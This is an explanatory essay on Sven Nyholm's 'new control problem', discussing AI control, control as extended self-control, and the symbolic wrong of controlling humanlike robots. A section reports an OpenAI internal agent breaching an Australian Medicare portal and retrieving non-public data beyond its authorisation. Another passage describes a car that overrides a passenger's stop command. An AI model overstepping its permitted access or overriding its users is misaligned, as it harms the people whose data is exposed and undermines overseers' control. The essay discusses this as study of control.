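# Sven Nyholm's "new control problem": when is human control over AI and humanoid robots good?

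## The usual control problem and what control consists of

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how people can avoid losing control over advanced AI systems. Computer scientists and philosophers have discussed it since the early 1950s, mostly on the assumption that people need control to stay safe. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) asked when it is unambiguously good, ethically, for people to have complete control over robots and AI. He called this the new control problem. He answered that control over AI can be good in itself when it amounts to self-control, but becomes suspect when it is control over a person or something that represents a person, such as a lifelike humanoid robot.

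Nyholm's starting example is a product presentation. In August 2021 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, announced a humanoid robot called the Tesla Bot. It existed only as a plan, and an actor in a body suit stood in for it on stage, as Morris (2021) reported in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*. The machine was to be 5 feet 8 inches tall, with a screen for a head, and would carry 45 pounds and run at five miles per hour. Musk presented these modest powers as a feature. The robot would be friendly, and the motoring site CarsGuide quotes him as saying that Tesla was designing it "so that you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". He also described Tesla's cars as robots on wheels. (CarsGuide and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's building Tesla Bots now, but don't panic* both have him calling them "semi-sentient", where Nyholm has "semi-conscious".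 Nothing in the argument turns on the difference.)

Nyholm took all this as a sign that Musk had been thinking about how to keep such robots under human control. But Nyholm doubted that safety was the only ethical question about controlling them, and he was struck that Musk left the others aside. The robot had a human shape but no face or personality, which makes it easy to treat as a tool or a slave.

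### The old control problem

The worry that machines will take control is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing voiced it in a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), on the BBC programme The '51 Society. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and at some stage people would have to "expect the machines to take control". In this forecast, Turing does not explain what would be bad about the outcome.

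In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and practice. Such machines act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. A bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot "efficiently interfere" with a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Nyholm quotes this rule but leaves out the middle, where Wiener explains that the action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene in time. The omission matters because an off switch is of little use to somebody who does not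 know when to press it. Wiener compared such a person to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because his body gives him no information about its position.

Wiener compared the problem with slavery. He granted that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but quickly turned to another fault. The owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, he reasoned, must often have dominated his duller master. The danger Wiener had in mind was therefore to the master. He called this a moral problem, but did not ask whether mastery over a machine could itself be wrong.

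Much of the present vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom was writing about systems that would far surpass people in their ability to reach goals, and he divided the possible remedies into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by confining it to a restricted environment or adding an off switch. The other kind, commonly called value alignment, shapes the system's goals so that they agree with human values. The Tesla Bot had a little of both, since its weakness and slowness were forms of capability control and its promised friendliness was a form of alignment.

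Alignment is hard because people can specify a goal badly, and a machine that pursues it efficiently could then harm them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and began to starve when his food did too.

Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy (2020), went further in *On Controllability of AI* and argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He gathered more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related terms, and condensed them into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Nearly everything on his list concerns avoiding harm or getting machines to do what people want. One entry concerns whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy", which suggests that control might matter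 for more than safety, but Yampolskiy does not pursue the idea. Nyholm mentions one further reason for wanting control, which also treats control as a means, in this case to holding someone to account. It comes from the debates about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where it may be unclear who is responsible when a machine kills somebody if no human directly controls it.

Developers treat control in much the same way today. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes managing risk through sealed-off training environments, monitoring, and a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

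### Is Nyholm fair to Bostrom and Russell?

According to Nyholm, Bostrom and Russell write as if more control were always better and any loss of it bad. Their definitions of the problem, as quoted by Yampolskiy, support this reading because neither allows for a kind of control that people ought not to want. Bostrom defines the problem as how to control "what the superintelligence would do", and Russell defines it as how to keep arbitrarily intelligent systems "strictly under human control".

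Russell and Bostrom are more selective, though, about the form that control should take. The Midas story is a warning against machines that follow commands too literally, and Russell proposes machines that learn what people prefer and stay uncertain about it. In Bostrom's second formulation, also on Yampolskiy's list, the AI should achieve what people "would have wished" after long and hard thought. Such a machine might need very few orders. So neither Russell nor Bostrom wants people to direct everything a machine does.

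Bostrom took harm to digital minds seriously in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described "mind crime", in which an AI might run simulations so detailed that the simulated minds have moral status, and then abuse or destroy those minds. He listed this among the "malignant failure modes" in the chapter just before the one on the control problem. Because it is the AI that harms the minds inside it, the obvious remedy is tighter human control over the AI. The passage is therefore no evidence that Bostrom saw human control over an AI as a possible wrong to that AI.

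Bostrom's other work comes closer to Nyholm's question. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, list both the need to keep thinking machines from doing harm and the moral status of the machines themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the world with digital minds*, consider digital minds whose moral claims might be stronger than any human being's, and they call for planning about which such minds to create. Both chapters came out before Nyholm's paper. An undated essay on Bostrom's website, *The Interests of Digital Minds*, puts the concern most plainly, as one about "how we affect AIs". None of these works is a reply to Nyholm, but they do limit his criticism, which fairly describes how Bostrom and Russell frame the control problem but not Bostrom's views on machines in general.

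### Five aspects of control

The new control problem is about complete control, so it depends on what complete control would be. Nyholm draws three observations about control from the philosophical literature. The first is that control can be more or less direct. A driver who turns the steering wheel controls the car's direction directly, while a passenger who gives instructions to a chauffeur controls it indirectly. Similarly, people can't simply will a bad mood away, but they have indirect control over it if they know that jazz or hot chocolate usually helps. The second is that control can be more or less robust, meaning that it holds up in a wider or narrower range of circumstances. A skilled driver stays in control in bad weather and when tired, while a poor one may do so only when alert and on a dry road.

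His remaining observation is that control has several aspects, and that a person may have a lot of one and hardly any of another. Nyholm lists five and allows that there may be more:

1. whether the thing aligns with, or tracks, one's values, wishes or instructions;
2. whether one understands it, and in how much detail;
3. whether one can monitor it;
4. whether one can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily;
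5. whether one can change, update or stop it.

When a woman rides to work in a self-driving car, she and the manufacturer each have some control over it, but neither has complete control. The car tracks her wishes if it takes her to the office by a route and at a speed she would accept. If it races past a school to get her there on time, it doesn't track her wishes, even though it follows her instruction. She understands the car only roughly. The engineers who trained it understand much more, though not every pattern in its neural networks. She can monitor the car by watching the road and the display, as long as she stays awake. How precisely she can intervene depends on the car's controls. A wheel and a brake pedal allow fine correction, a voice command allows less, and a single emergency button allows one crude intervention. She can end the trip, but only the manufacturer can rewrite the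 software or withdraw the whole fleet.

Gaps of this kind can be fatal. Nyholm recalls that in 2018 an experimental self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian, the first such death. A safety driver was on board but seems not to have had enough control to prevent it. Wiener gave almost the same example in 1960, when he wrote that a car may already have run into a wall by the time people react and stop it.

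Nyholm defines maximum control as having every aspect of control in full, especially if that control is also robust across the widest range of circumstances. A passenger with maximum control over the car would understand its software completely, see whatever the sensors register, be able to correct any movement and rewrite or switch off the system at will, and keep all these powers at night in a snowstorm. No actual passenger has nearly this much control. However, Yampolskiy describes a very simple program, one that plays tic-tac-toe and whose source code people can check line by line, as "in every sense fully controllable". For the AI systems that worry people, complete control is an ideal, and Daniela Vacek has since disputed whether it is the right ideal to ask about.

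The first aspect, tracking a person's wishes, is the most debatable of the five. If it is part of control, then a friendly robot is to some extent under control just by being friendly, which is how Nyholm reads Musk's promise. Yet a neighbour who happens to cut the hedge the way one likes is not under one's control. The word "tracks" helps here because it suggests that the thing would change its behaviour if the wishes changed, which mere agreement does not guarantee.

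### Control as a means and control as an end

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from non-instrumental value, which it has in itself and which can be good or bad. A seat belt has instrumental value because it prevents injuries. Many people would regard friendship as good in itself, and humiliation as bad in itself even if nothing further comes of it. In the old control problem, control has only instrumental value. Nyholm thinks this is about right for AI systems that are plainly tools, where control is usually good because losing it is risky.

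Control can backfire even as a means to safety. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" and describes four ways the car might respond. Under explicit control, it stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from a workout. Nyholm discusses the first case, in which instant obedience could cause a major crash.

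Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to the AI, but that "neither option provides control and safety". The motorway case is not enough to support that conclusion, since the car that pulls over seems to provide a fair amount of both. His wider argument is that people sometimes give contradictory or malevolent orders, so leaving them in control is unsafe, but a machine that overrules them has taken control from them. He is also considering the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, rather than a car.

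The example also shows less about complete control than it first seems to. The car on the motorway follows the passenger's instruction but goes against her wishes, since she presumably did not want a crash. By Nyholm's own list, she therefore lacks part of the first aspect of control. The case does show that direct control can be unsafe, but that is still an instrumental complaint. To find control that is good or bad in itself, Nyholm asks of each case who is controlling whom or what.

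## When controlling an AI system is a form of self-control

People generally approve of self-control, and Nyholm's first thesis builds on this. He argues that if human control over an AI system can count as a form of self-control, then it might in certain respects be good in itself as well as useful. Because the thesis is conditional, anyone applying it to an actual machine has to show both that self-control is good in itself and that controlling the machine is a form of self-control.

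### Why self-control might be good in itself

Nyholm finds support in several traditions for the idea that self-control is good in itself. The Stoics considered it part of virtue, which they valued for its own sake. Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that self-control can seem part of a person's "inner worth", though he thought it unconditionally good only when joined to a good will. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats self-control as an aspect of human dignity. Self-control also seems to be part of personal autonomy, which many people value for more than its results.

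Nyholm adds two examples that go beyond self-control. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists "control over one's environment", by which she means political participation, work and property, among ten capabilities that belong to a good and dignified life. People also admire the gymnast Simone Biles for her control over her body and a violinist for control over the violin, and would do so even if nothing useful came of it.

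These examples don't all support the same conclusion. Nussbaum's capability is mostly a matter of rights, and a citizen can vote, hold a job and own a house without controlling any intelligent machine. The violin is a harder case because it is not part of the violinist. Nyholm himself distinguishes controlling oneself from controlling an instrument, and contrasts both with controlling another person. Perhaps the violinist really masters her own hands and ears. If so, people are admiring a skill that took her years to acquire, and somebody who gets a fine sonata from an AI system by typing one line has no such skill. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* draws a relevant distinction between boosting people's natural intelligence and enabling them to behave as if they had more of it. The comparison with virtuosity therefore helps Nyholm only where steering the AI system is difficult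 and the user has learned to do it well.

### From the self to the machine

Nyholm describes two ways in which controlling an AI system can be a form of self-control. The first concerns agency. Computer scientists call a system an agent if it perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals. This is much less than most philosophers require, but it still excludes simple tools such as frying pans. If an AI system pursues human goals, one can think of people as acting through it. Their agency then extends into the system, and controlling it is extended self-control, or control over their own extended agency.

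Nyholm supports the claim about goals by citing Russell, who thinks that the goals of AI systems ought to be human ones, and the philosopher Elena Popa. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa (2021) argues that even when a system sets goals for itself, these are sub-goals that serve a purpose people chose. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that no programmer listed, and it may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. Overestimating the risk makes sense if the overall goal, which the designers set, is to get people to seek help.

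Popa gives a good argument that people are responsible for what AI systems do, but it doesn't show that the system is part of anyone's self. An employee may also spend the whole day on goals the employer set, and nobody concludes that the employee is part of the employer's self.

Nyholm's other argument relies on the idea of the extended mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an object outside the skull, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role in the person's thinking and is constantly at hand, easy to use and reliable. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, apply the idea to AI. They define a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element that is coupled to a person in a way that enables or improves the person's cognition, and whose benefit disappears when the element does. If an AI system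 does part of a person's thinking in this way, then the person controls their own thinking by controlling the system.

Nyholm also applies the thesis to groups. The staff of a hospital or the police in a district may use an AI system as part of their joint work, and some philosophers hold that such groups are agents in their own right. If they are, an organisation that keeps its AI systems under control would be exercising organisational self-control. Nyholm regards this as a virtue, and he would count a military unit's failure to control the dangerous AI technologies it uses as a vice.

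The thesis has less support when it is applied to groups instead of persons. Kant and Waldron were writing about the worth and dignity of persons, and it is hard to say what the dignity of a social media company would be. Also, an organisation controls itself largely by having some people give orders to others, which few would call good in itself. The idea that an organisation can be conscientious or reckless still supports the thesis, and people do judge organisations in those terms.

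### Part of the user or a delegate?

Not every use of AI extends the user's mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold give the example of translation. Someone who gives a whole novel to a translation program and collects the result has outsourced the work. But the program does extend the user's mind if the user knows a little of both languages and works through the text with it, leaving it the easy sentences and correcting its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the program's "lack of autonomy" crucial here, because if the program were autonomous, it and the user would be collaborating.

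This is awkward for Nyholm, because the old control problem is about systems that find their own means to a goal. An AI agent that works alone on a task for hours is much more like the novel translator than the notebook. *Is it Me?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted avatars in virtual reality, describes agents that "displace authorship and decision-making" instead of extending the user's agency. If a system must lack autonomy to extend the self, the systems that most clearly belong to the self are the ones people least fear losing control over.

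A defender of Nyholm could give up the extended mind thesis and keep extended agency, because people can act through others. Noller (2024) argues in *Extended human agency* that AI extends human agency both instrumentally and morally. A client whose lawyer signs a contract on her behalf has, for most purposes, signed it. But she is not exercising self-control when she instructs her lawyer, and it would be disturbing if she had complete control over him. So the more an AI system resembles a delegate, the less the value of self-control can justify controlling it.

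Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept that AI can be part of the self but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that AI already shapes what people notice and believe before they deliberate, and that safety therefore cannot come from external control of either party. They call instead for "co-regulation", in which human and machine constrain each other. Ordinary self-control isn't entirely one-way either, since moods and habits affect the judgement that is supposed to govern them. Still, their argument weakens one of Nyholm's five aspects of control. If a chatbot has helped to form a person's wishes, its tracking of those wishes is poor evidence that the person is in charge.

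### When vendor and user share control

A woman who writes every day with an AI assistant can steer it and stop using it, but only the vendor can retrain it. Popa's argument suggests that the assistant is mainly an extension of the vendor, because that is where its goals come from. On the extended mind view, it is an extension of the woman, because it supports her thinking. Nyholm does not say which view should prevail when the two conflict.

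The choice matters because it can change whether the same act is judged good or bad. Suppose the vendor changes the assistant so that it quietly favours the products of paying partners. If the assistant is part of the vendor's agency, the vendor has exercised organisational self-control. If it is part of the woman's mind, the vendor has altered part of another person without asking her, and Nyholm regards control over other people as bad in itself.

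Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that users' mental laziness and companies' pursuit of profit could lead to extenders that users lose control of, and recommend that people be able to give up an extender without being disabled by its absence. For personal assistants, then, the value of extended self-control is a reason to move control from the vendor to the user. Safety may be a reason not to, since a vendor may need to repair or withdraw a dangerous system even if its users disagree.

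### What people lose when they cede control

Nyholm thinks people who lose control over an AI system they are using for their own aims may lose some autonomy and dignity as well as safety. He compares this to drinking too much, getting into a car and losing control of it.

The comparison fits some losses of control much better than others. The drunk driver's self-control failed before he lost control of the car, when he drank and then decided to drive. A sober driver whose brakes give out without warning also loses control of the car, but not in an undignified way. Somebody who gives an untested AI agent access to his bank account is like the drunk driver. If a well-tested system fails in a way that its user could not have foreseen, the user has mostly been unlucky, and it seems wrong to say that his self-control failed.

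Another reason to mind losing control does not require AI to be part of the self. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree. His paper does not cite Nyholm's, which came out after Sparrow submitted his in September 2022. Sparrow starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers in control might keep people as pets "if we're lucky", and objects that people would still be pets even if the computers treated them kindly.

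He takes his account of freedom from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. This holds even if it never interferes, so a benevolent dictator who leaves his subjects alone still dominates them.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest it and, as a last resort, check it, as citizens can overthrow a government. This is his reply to the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that people could not check such a system. In his view, people would be unfree even if the system were certain never to want to harm anybody, because it could still do so if it wanted to. He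 admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. People might remain free if the system's design made it impossible for it to want to act against them, but he doubts that anybody could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

I find nothing in Nyholm's drunk driver that explains as well why a perfectly safe future might still be a bad one.

 

However, Sparrow defends freedom from a machine's control, which is less than complete control over the machine. Pettit's free citizens don't control one another, but they can look each other in the eye because none of them has arbitrary power over the rest. People could have the same security without controlling a superintelligence by never building one, and Sparrow thinks anyone who takes the risk seriously should reconsider AI research altogether. His argument also has little bearing on weak systems such as spam filters, which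 can be a nuisance when their owners can't control them but don't dominate anyone.

### Control in the service of a bad aim

Suppose that a fraudster has excellent control over an AI system that he uses to write letters to pensioners. If this is extended self-control, Nyholm's thesis seems to imply that there is something good in it. Kant's proviso about the good will suggests that there isn't, and in the same passage of the *Groundwork* he says that a scoundrel's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. One could also hold that the fraudster's control has a little value in itself, as a burglar's deftness might, but that the badness of his purpose far outweighs it. Nyholm's phrase "in certain respects" is compatible with either view.

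On both answers, complete control that is a form of self-control is unambiguously good only if its aim is also acceptable. Nyholm adds that people can want too much control, as the expression "control freak" implies. Someone who insists on approving every word of an AI assistant's routine emails may have complete control over the assistant and still be making a mistake.

Nyholm concludes that, from the point of view of control, the best AI systems are those that extend people's own agency. This conclusion is most convincing as a comparison between kinds of machine. Someone who controls such a system for a decent aim is at least not controlling somebody else. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that such control is good in itself.

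### The Medicare breach

A recent incident can serve as a test of organisational self-control, although Nyholm does not apply the idea to this case himself. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

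Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported in November that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

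The word "unsafe" covers much of this. Albanese himself gave a safety reason when he said that there might be more serious implications in other areas. Calling the breach a failure of organisational self-control adds that it was part of OpenAI's own conduct. That description fits the case fairly well because OpenAI both built and ran the agent. It also covers the delay. A company that takes weeks to find out what its own agent has done, and about another month to tell the agency concerned, has poor control over its own conduct even if nobody gets hurt.

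But the agent also used means that OpenAI says it had not authorised, which makes it look more like a delegate than a part of the company. Ordinary ideas of responsibility can also serve most of the same purposes. A review for the Australian government suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Like a law about dangerous dogs, which does not treat the dog as part of its owner, such a law would not need to treat the model as part of the company.

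The language of self-control adds a judgement about the company's character, which would stand even if the portal had held nothing private. It doesn't establish that OpenAI's control over its agents is good in itself. Australians have reason to want that control to protect their own data, whether or not they see self-control as a virtue in companies.

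## Why controlling a humanlike robot may be wrong

People admire self-control but rarely admire control over others, and Nyholm extends this judgement to machines. His second thesis is that controlling an AI agent might be bad in itself, as controlling a human being is, if the agent is a person or represents one. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons in the full moral sense, so he relies mostly on the idea that they can represent persons. He thinks complete control over a lifelike robot can be objectionable even if the robot has no mind.

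### From persons to their likenesses

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Wanting complete control over another person is bad in itself.
2. A robot that looks and behaves like a human being represents a person.
3. So wanting complete control over such a robot represents something that is bad in itself.

Nyholm supports step 1 with the extreme case of slavery and with employers who control their workers too much. He has in mind control over mature adults, whom one ought to treat as equals. The argument doesn't depend on the robot feeling or wanting anything, and controlling the robot doesn't wrong it. Any wrong would be symbolic, meaning that the act is objectionable for what it represents even if it harms nobody present. For example, burning a politician in effigy may wrong the politician, but it doesn't wrong the straw figure.

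The argument needs a further premise, because something can represent a bad thing without being bad itself. Crime novels represent murder, and few people object to them. Nyholm comes close to providing one when he says that violence against humanlike robots can be problematic because it glorifies violence against people. The conclusion then applies only when the controller in some way expresses approval of controlling people, or a wish to do it.

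Step 3 also does not follow from step 2. A puppeteer has nearly complete control over a figure that represents a person, and audiences admire the skill. In the story, the puppet may be a king whom nobody commands. So someone can control a humanlike figure without appearing to control a person. The argument fits robot servants better, because they take orders in real kitchens and factories, where this can look like one person commanding another.

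### What makes a symbol bad

Nyholm cites the philosopher Andrew Sneddon for the general idea that symbols have value. John Danaher, who writes on the ethics of technology, explains Sneddon's account in the blog post *Why do symbols matter and how much do they matter?* (2015). On this account, harms happen to individuals, and people care about them for that reason. Rights govern how people relate to one another, but their purpose is to protect individuals. Symbols are relational both in what they are and in why they matter. They stand for something to somebody, and they matter because of how they shape people's relations with others and with the world.

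This explains how controlling a mindless robot could be wrong, since the relation at stake is between the owner and other people. Sneddon offers two models for weighing symbols. A bad symbol may be like a risk, which matters because of the harm it could lead to, or like an insult, which can violate a duty of respect even when it hurts nobody. Nyholm needs the insult model because he thinks the problem with control over a humanlike robot may be non-instrumental. But an insult has a target, and it isn't obvious whom the owner of a lifelike robot insults.

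The target is clearer in *Robots, rape, and representation* (Sparrow, 2017), where Sparrow imagines a sex robot that looks like a woman and can refuse sex and struggle, but feels nothing. He argues that a man who forces himself on it still represents the rape of a woman, and that building such a robot to cater to that fantasy expresses disrespect for women. One objection is that the act represents only something done to a robot. Sparrow replies that nobody can rape a robot, so the scripted refusals would have no point unless they referred to women.

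Sparrow also suspects that such robots would lead to more rapes, but he knows that many people reject similar claims about films and video games. Without that claim, he thinks, the case against enjoying the representation has to rest on virtue ethics, which judges people's characters, including what they take pleasure in. This could supply Nyholm's missing premise, since someone who longs for a humanlike thing that always obeys may have a domineering character. But it also narrows the thesis. A nurse who wants an off switch on a lifelike robot because it might drop a patient takes no pleasure in mastery and shows no vice.

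Sparrow also objects to avoiding the problem by building a sex robot that always consents, because such a robot represents a woman who never refuses. A household robot under complete control never refuses either, so by the same reasoning it represents a servant who cannot say no. Sparrow advises designers to make sex robots look so much like machines that sex with them represents only sex with a robot.

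### Four robots

Suppose someone has complete control over four robots, including the ability to rewrite their software and stop them mid-sentence.

The first is the faceless Tesla Bot. Nyholm thinks its human form is unnecessary, and that controlling later versions might become morally controversial if they looked and acted more human. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that the robot's blankness makes it easy to treat as a slave. If a blank human figure represents a person stripped of individuality, adding a face might make what it symbolizes less objectionable. More probably, the faceless robot is just a weak symbol, since observers can see it as a machine with arms. Still, Nyholm's rule that control becomes more problematic as robots become more humanlike is less certain than it sounds.

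Erica, which the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro created, looks like a real woman. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) class it as the robotic twin of an imaginary person. Observers would almost certainly recognize that Erica represents a woman, and stopping it in mid-sentence would look like silencing one. Nyholm and colleagues also warn that female robots in service and caretaking roles may reinforce assumptions about women's place in society. But because Erica is not a copy of any actual woman, any insult would be to women or people in general.

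Ishiguro has also built a robotic copy of himself. Nyholm thinks that Ishiguro's control over this robot might be less bad than control over Erica, because when Ishiguro controls his own double, he may be exercising extended self-control. If only likeness to a human being mattered, controlling the double would be at least as bad, so the argument also depends on how the controller is related to the person represented. It depends on what observers know too, because the robot would look exactly the same if Ishiguro handed the controls to an assistant.

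The worst case is controlling a robotic double of someone else. Nyholm asks his readers to imagine that somebody makes a robotic copy of them and keeps complete control over it, or sells it to a buyer who does. In this case a particular person, the one who was copied, has a complaint. Nyholm concludes that people who want complete control over humanoid robots should not model them on real individuals, except perhaps themselves.

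Many readers will share his discomfort, but it may not come only from control. Consent to being copied seems to matter at least as much. Finding that a neighbour had built a robot double of oneself would be disturbing even if he only stood it in his hall. If an actress had licensed the copy for a fee, much of the discomfort would disappear, even though the buyer would have just as much control.

### Who has to see the symbol?

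According to Sparrow, the meaning of an act depends on how the relevant community would understand it if they saw or heard about it. A man cannot change that meaning on his own by saying that he desires the robot purely as a robot. Sparrow leaves open whether the meaning depends on what most people actually conclude or on what a well-informed, representative member of the community would conclude.

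Neither standard clearly favours Nyholm. If the standard is how most people react, complete control over a robot may not represent much when it isn't on display, because much of what makes the control complete is invisible. Someone who watches a robot fetch coffee cannot tell whether its owner can rewrite its software, and a free employee might fetch coffee in the same way. A well-informed observer would know about the control, but would also know that the robot has no mind and that its owner may only want to stop it from scalding anyone. The symbolism is strongest when people advertise the control, as Musk did on stage.

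Good intentions don't settle the meaning either, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson found. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) explained that by slaves she meant "servants you own". She argued that having servants is good and useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she said that she regretted the title. Because of the history of slavery, people could not stop thinking of slaves as owned humans, and they took her to be recommending cruelty. Bryson's printed explanation did not change how these people understood one word, so the owner of a lifelike servant is unlikely to do better with a private explanation.

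But communities can change what their symbols mean. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, agrees that sex robots will plausibly be bad symbols but calls this symbolism "not essential, or incorrigible, or decisive". He infers that the consequences matter most. Since these are very hard to predict, he would treat developing such robots as a social experiment, with ethical standards like those for medical research.

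Philosophers who think that some things should not be for sale face a similar difficulty. *The real symbolic limit of markets*, a paper in *Analysis*, describes the challenge as finding a symbolic objection that doesn't depend on bad consequences and isn't really a case for changing what the practice means. It argues that selling certain goods necessarily sends a signal that people ought not to send. Controlling a lifelike robot doesn't seem to send such a signal necessarily, because a society could come to regard these robots much as it regards puppets. But nobody can bring about that change by announcing it, and until it happens, people whose ancestors were slaves have reason to dislike seeing lifelike robots controlled.

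### Bryson's reasons and Nyholm's

Bryson and Nyholm give designers much the same advice. She thinks that robots "should not be anthropoid if that can be helped", and that we can regard a robot as an extension of its user if its only goals come from that user. She also holds that people have obligations regarding robots but not really to them, which fits Nyholm's idea that controlling a humanlike robot could be wrong without wronging the robot. In Bryson's view, builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. Each robot would have a mass-produced body and a continuous backup of its memory, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human instead of a robot from a burning building.

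Their reasons differ. Bryson worries that people who mistake a robot for a person may give it time and affection they could have given to other people, and that institutions may wrongly blame machines for what their own staff decided. Much of her remedy is to give the public accurate information.

Nyholm's objection would remain even if everybody had that information. A family might know that their lifelike maid is an appliance, and order it about and switch it off during dinner. Bryson would have little to object to, except perhaps the maid's appearance. For Nyholm, the scene would still represent people controlling another person. Somebody who feels no unease about this family has little reason to accept Nyholm's argument and may find Bryson's sufficient.

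### The control dilemma and the ways out

The owner of a lifelike robot faces what Nyholm calls a control dilemma, because not controlling the robot may be unsafe and controlling it may be morally problematic. He would prefer that people not build such robots without a very strong reason. One possible exception is Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for children with autism, which may need a humanoid form to do its work. He suggests that even with Kaspar, people might avoid behaviour that seems to symbolise a wish to control a human being. The other way he offers out of the dilemma is to control the robot but signal distaste for doing so, or at least acknowledge that controlling real people is wrong.

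The two sides of the dilemma are not equally serious. Nyholm says that control over a robot that stands for a person may be "in poor taste", and that what it represents is "deeply morally problematic". The stronger phrase describes people trying to control other people, and a representation need not be as bad as what it represents. Lack of control, on the other hand, risks physical injury. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day, which could be deadly in a hospital.

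Nobody should remove a robot's emergency stop just because controlling something humanlike is in poor taste. So the symbolic objection is mainly a reason not to build a lifelike robot, or to change how it looks. It is a very weak reason not to control one already working among patients.

Showing distaste while controlling a humanlike robot would probably not help much. A slave owner who showed distaste when giving orders was still a slave owner. Distaste could matter more with a symbol of slavery than with slavery itself, because context affects what a symbol means. A museum, for example, can exhibit a slave collar without endorsing its use. But on Sparrow's account private discomfort changes nothing, and a routine apology would soon become meaningless. Apologising to a robot may also lead children to believe that it has feelings, which is the kind of mistake Bryson wants to prevent. Tact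 might help more. Kaspar's operators, for instance, could wait until the child has left before switching it off. A plainly mechanical face would be a better signal than any apology, but it would mean giving up the lifelike form.

### Humanoids and chatbots in 2026

Manufacturers are making many more humanoids than they did when Nyholm wrote. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 shipped in 2024, and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. However, they define a humanoid as anything shaped roughly like a person, with a head, arms and usually two legs. That definition would cover both the Tesla Bot and Erica, so the figures don't show how many are lifelike enough to worry Nyholm. Nyholm and colleagues distinguish stylised humanoids such as NAO and Pepper from realistic ones such as Erica, and his argument applies much more clearly to the realistic ones. Rachman and colleagues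 also expect much of the AI that will soon work in the physical world to take less human forms.

The way people talk to humanoids may matter as much as how the machines look. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident calls out "Make my bed, robot thing!" Somebody who talks like this evidently sees a machine, which makes the command a weaker symbol of control over a person. But the word "robot", from a Czech term for forced labour, has linked humanlike machines to servitude since Karel Čapek introduced it in a 1920 play about artificial workers who rebel.

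Chatbots are a bigger difficulty for Nyholm's design advice, because a program can seem like a person without having a body. In 2022 he expected the systems that extend people's own agency to be mostly computer programs or robots without a human form. But in 2023 he and his colleagues observed that people attribute human qualities to chatbots because chatbots appear to talk.

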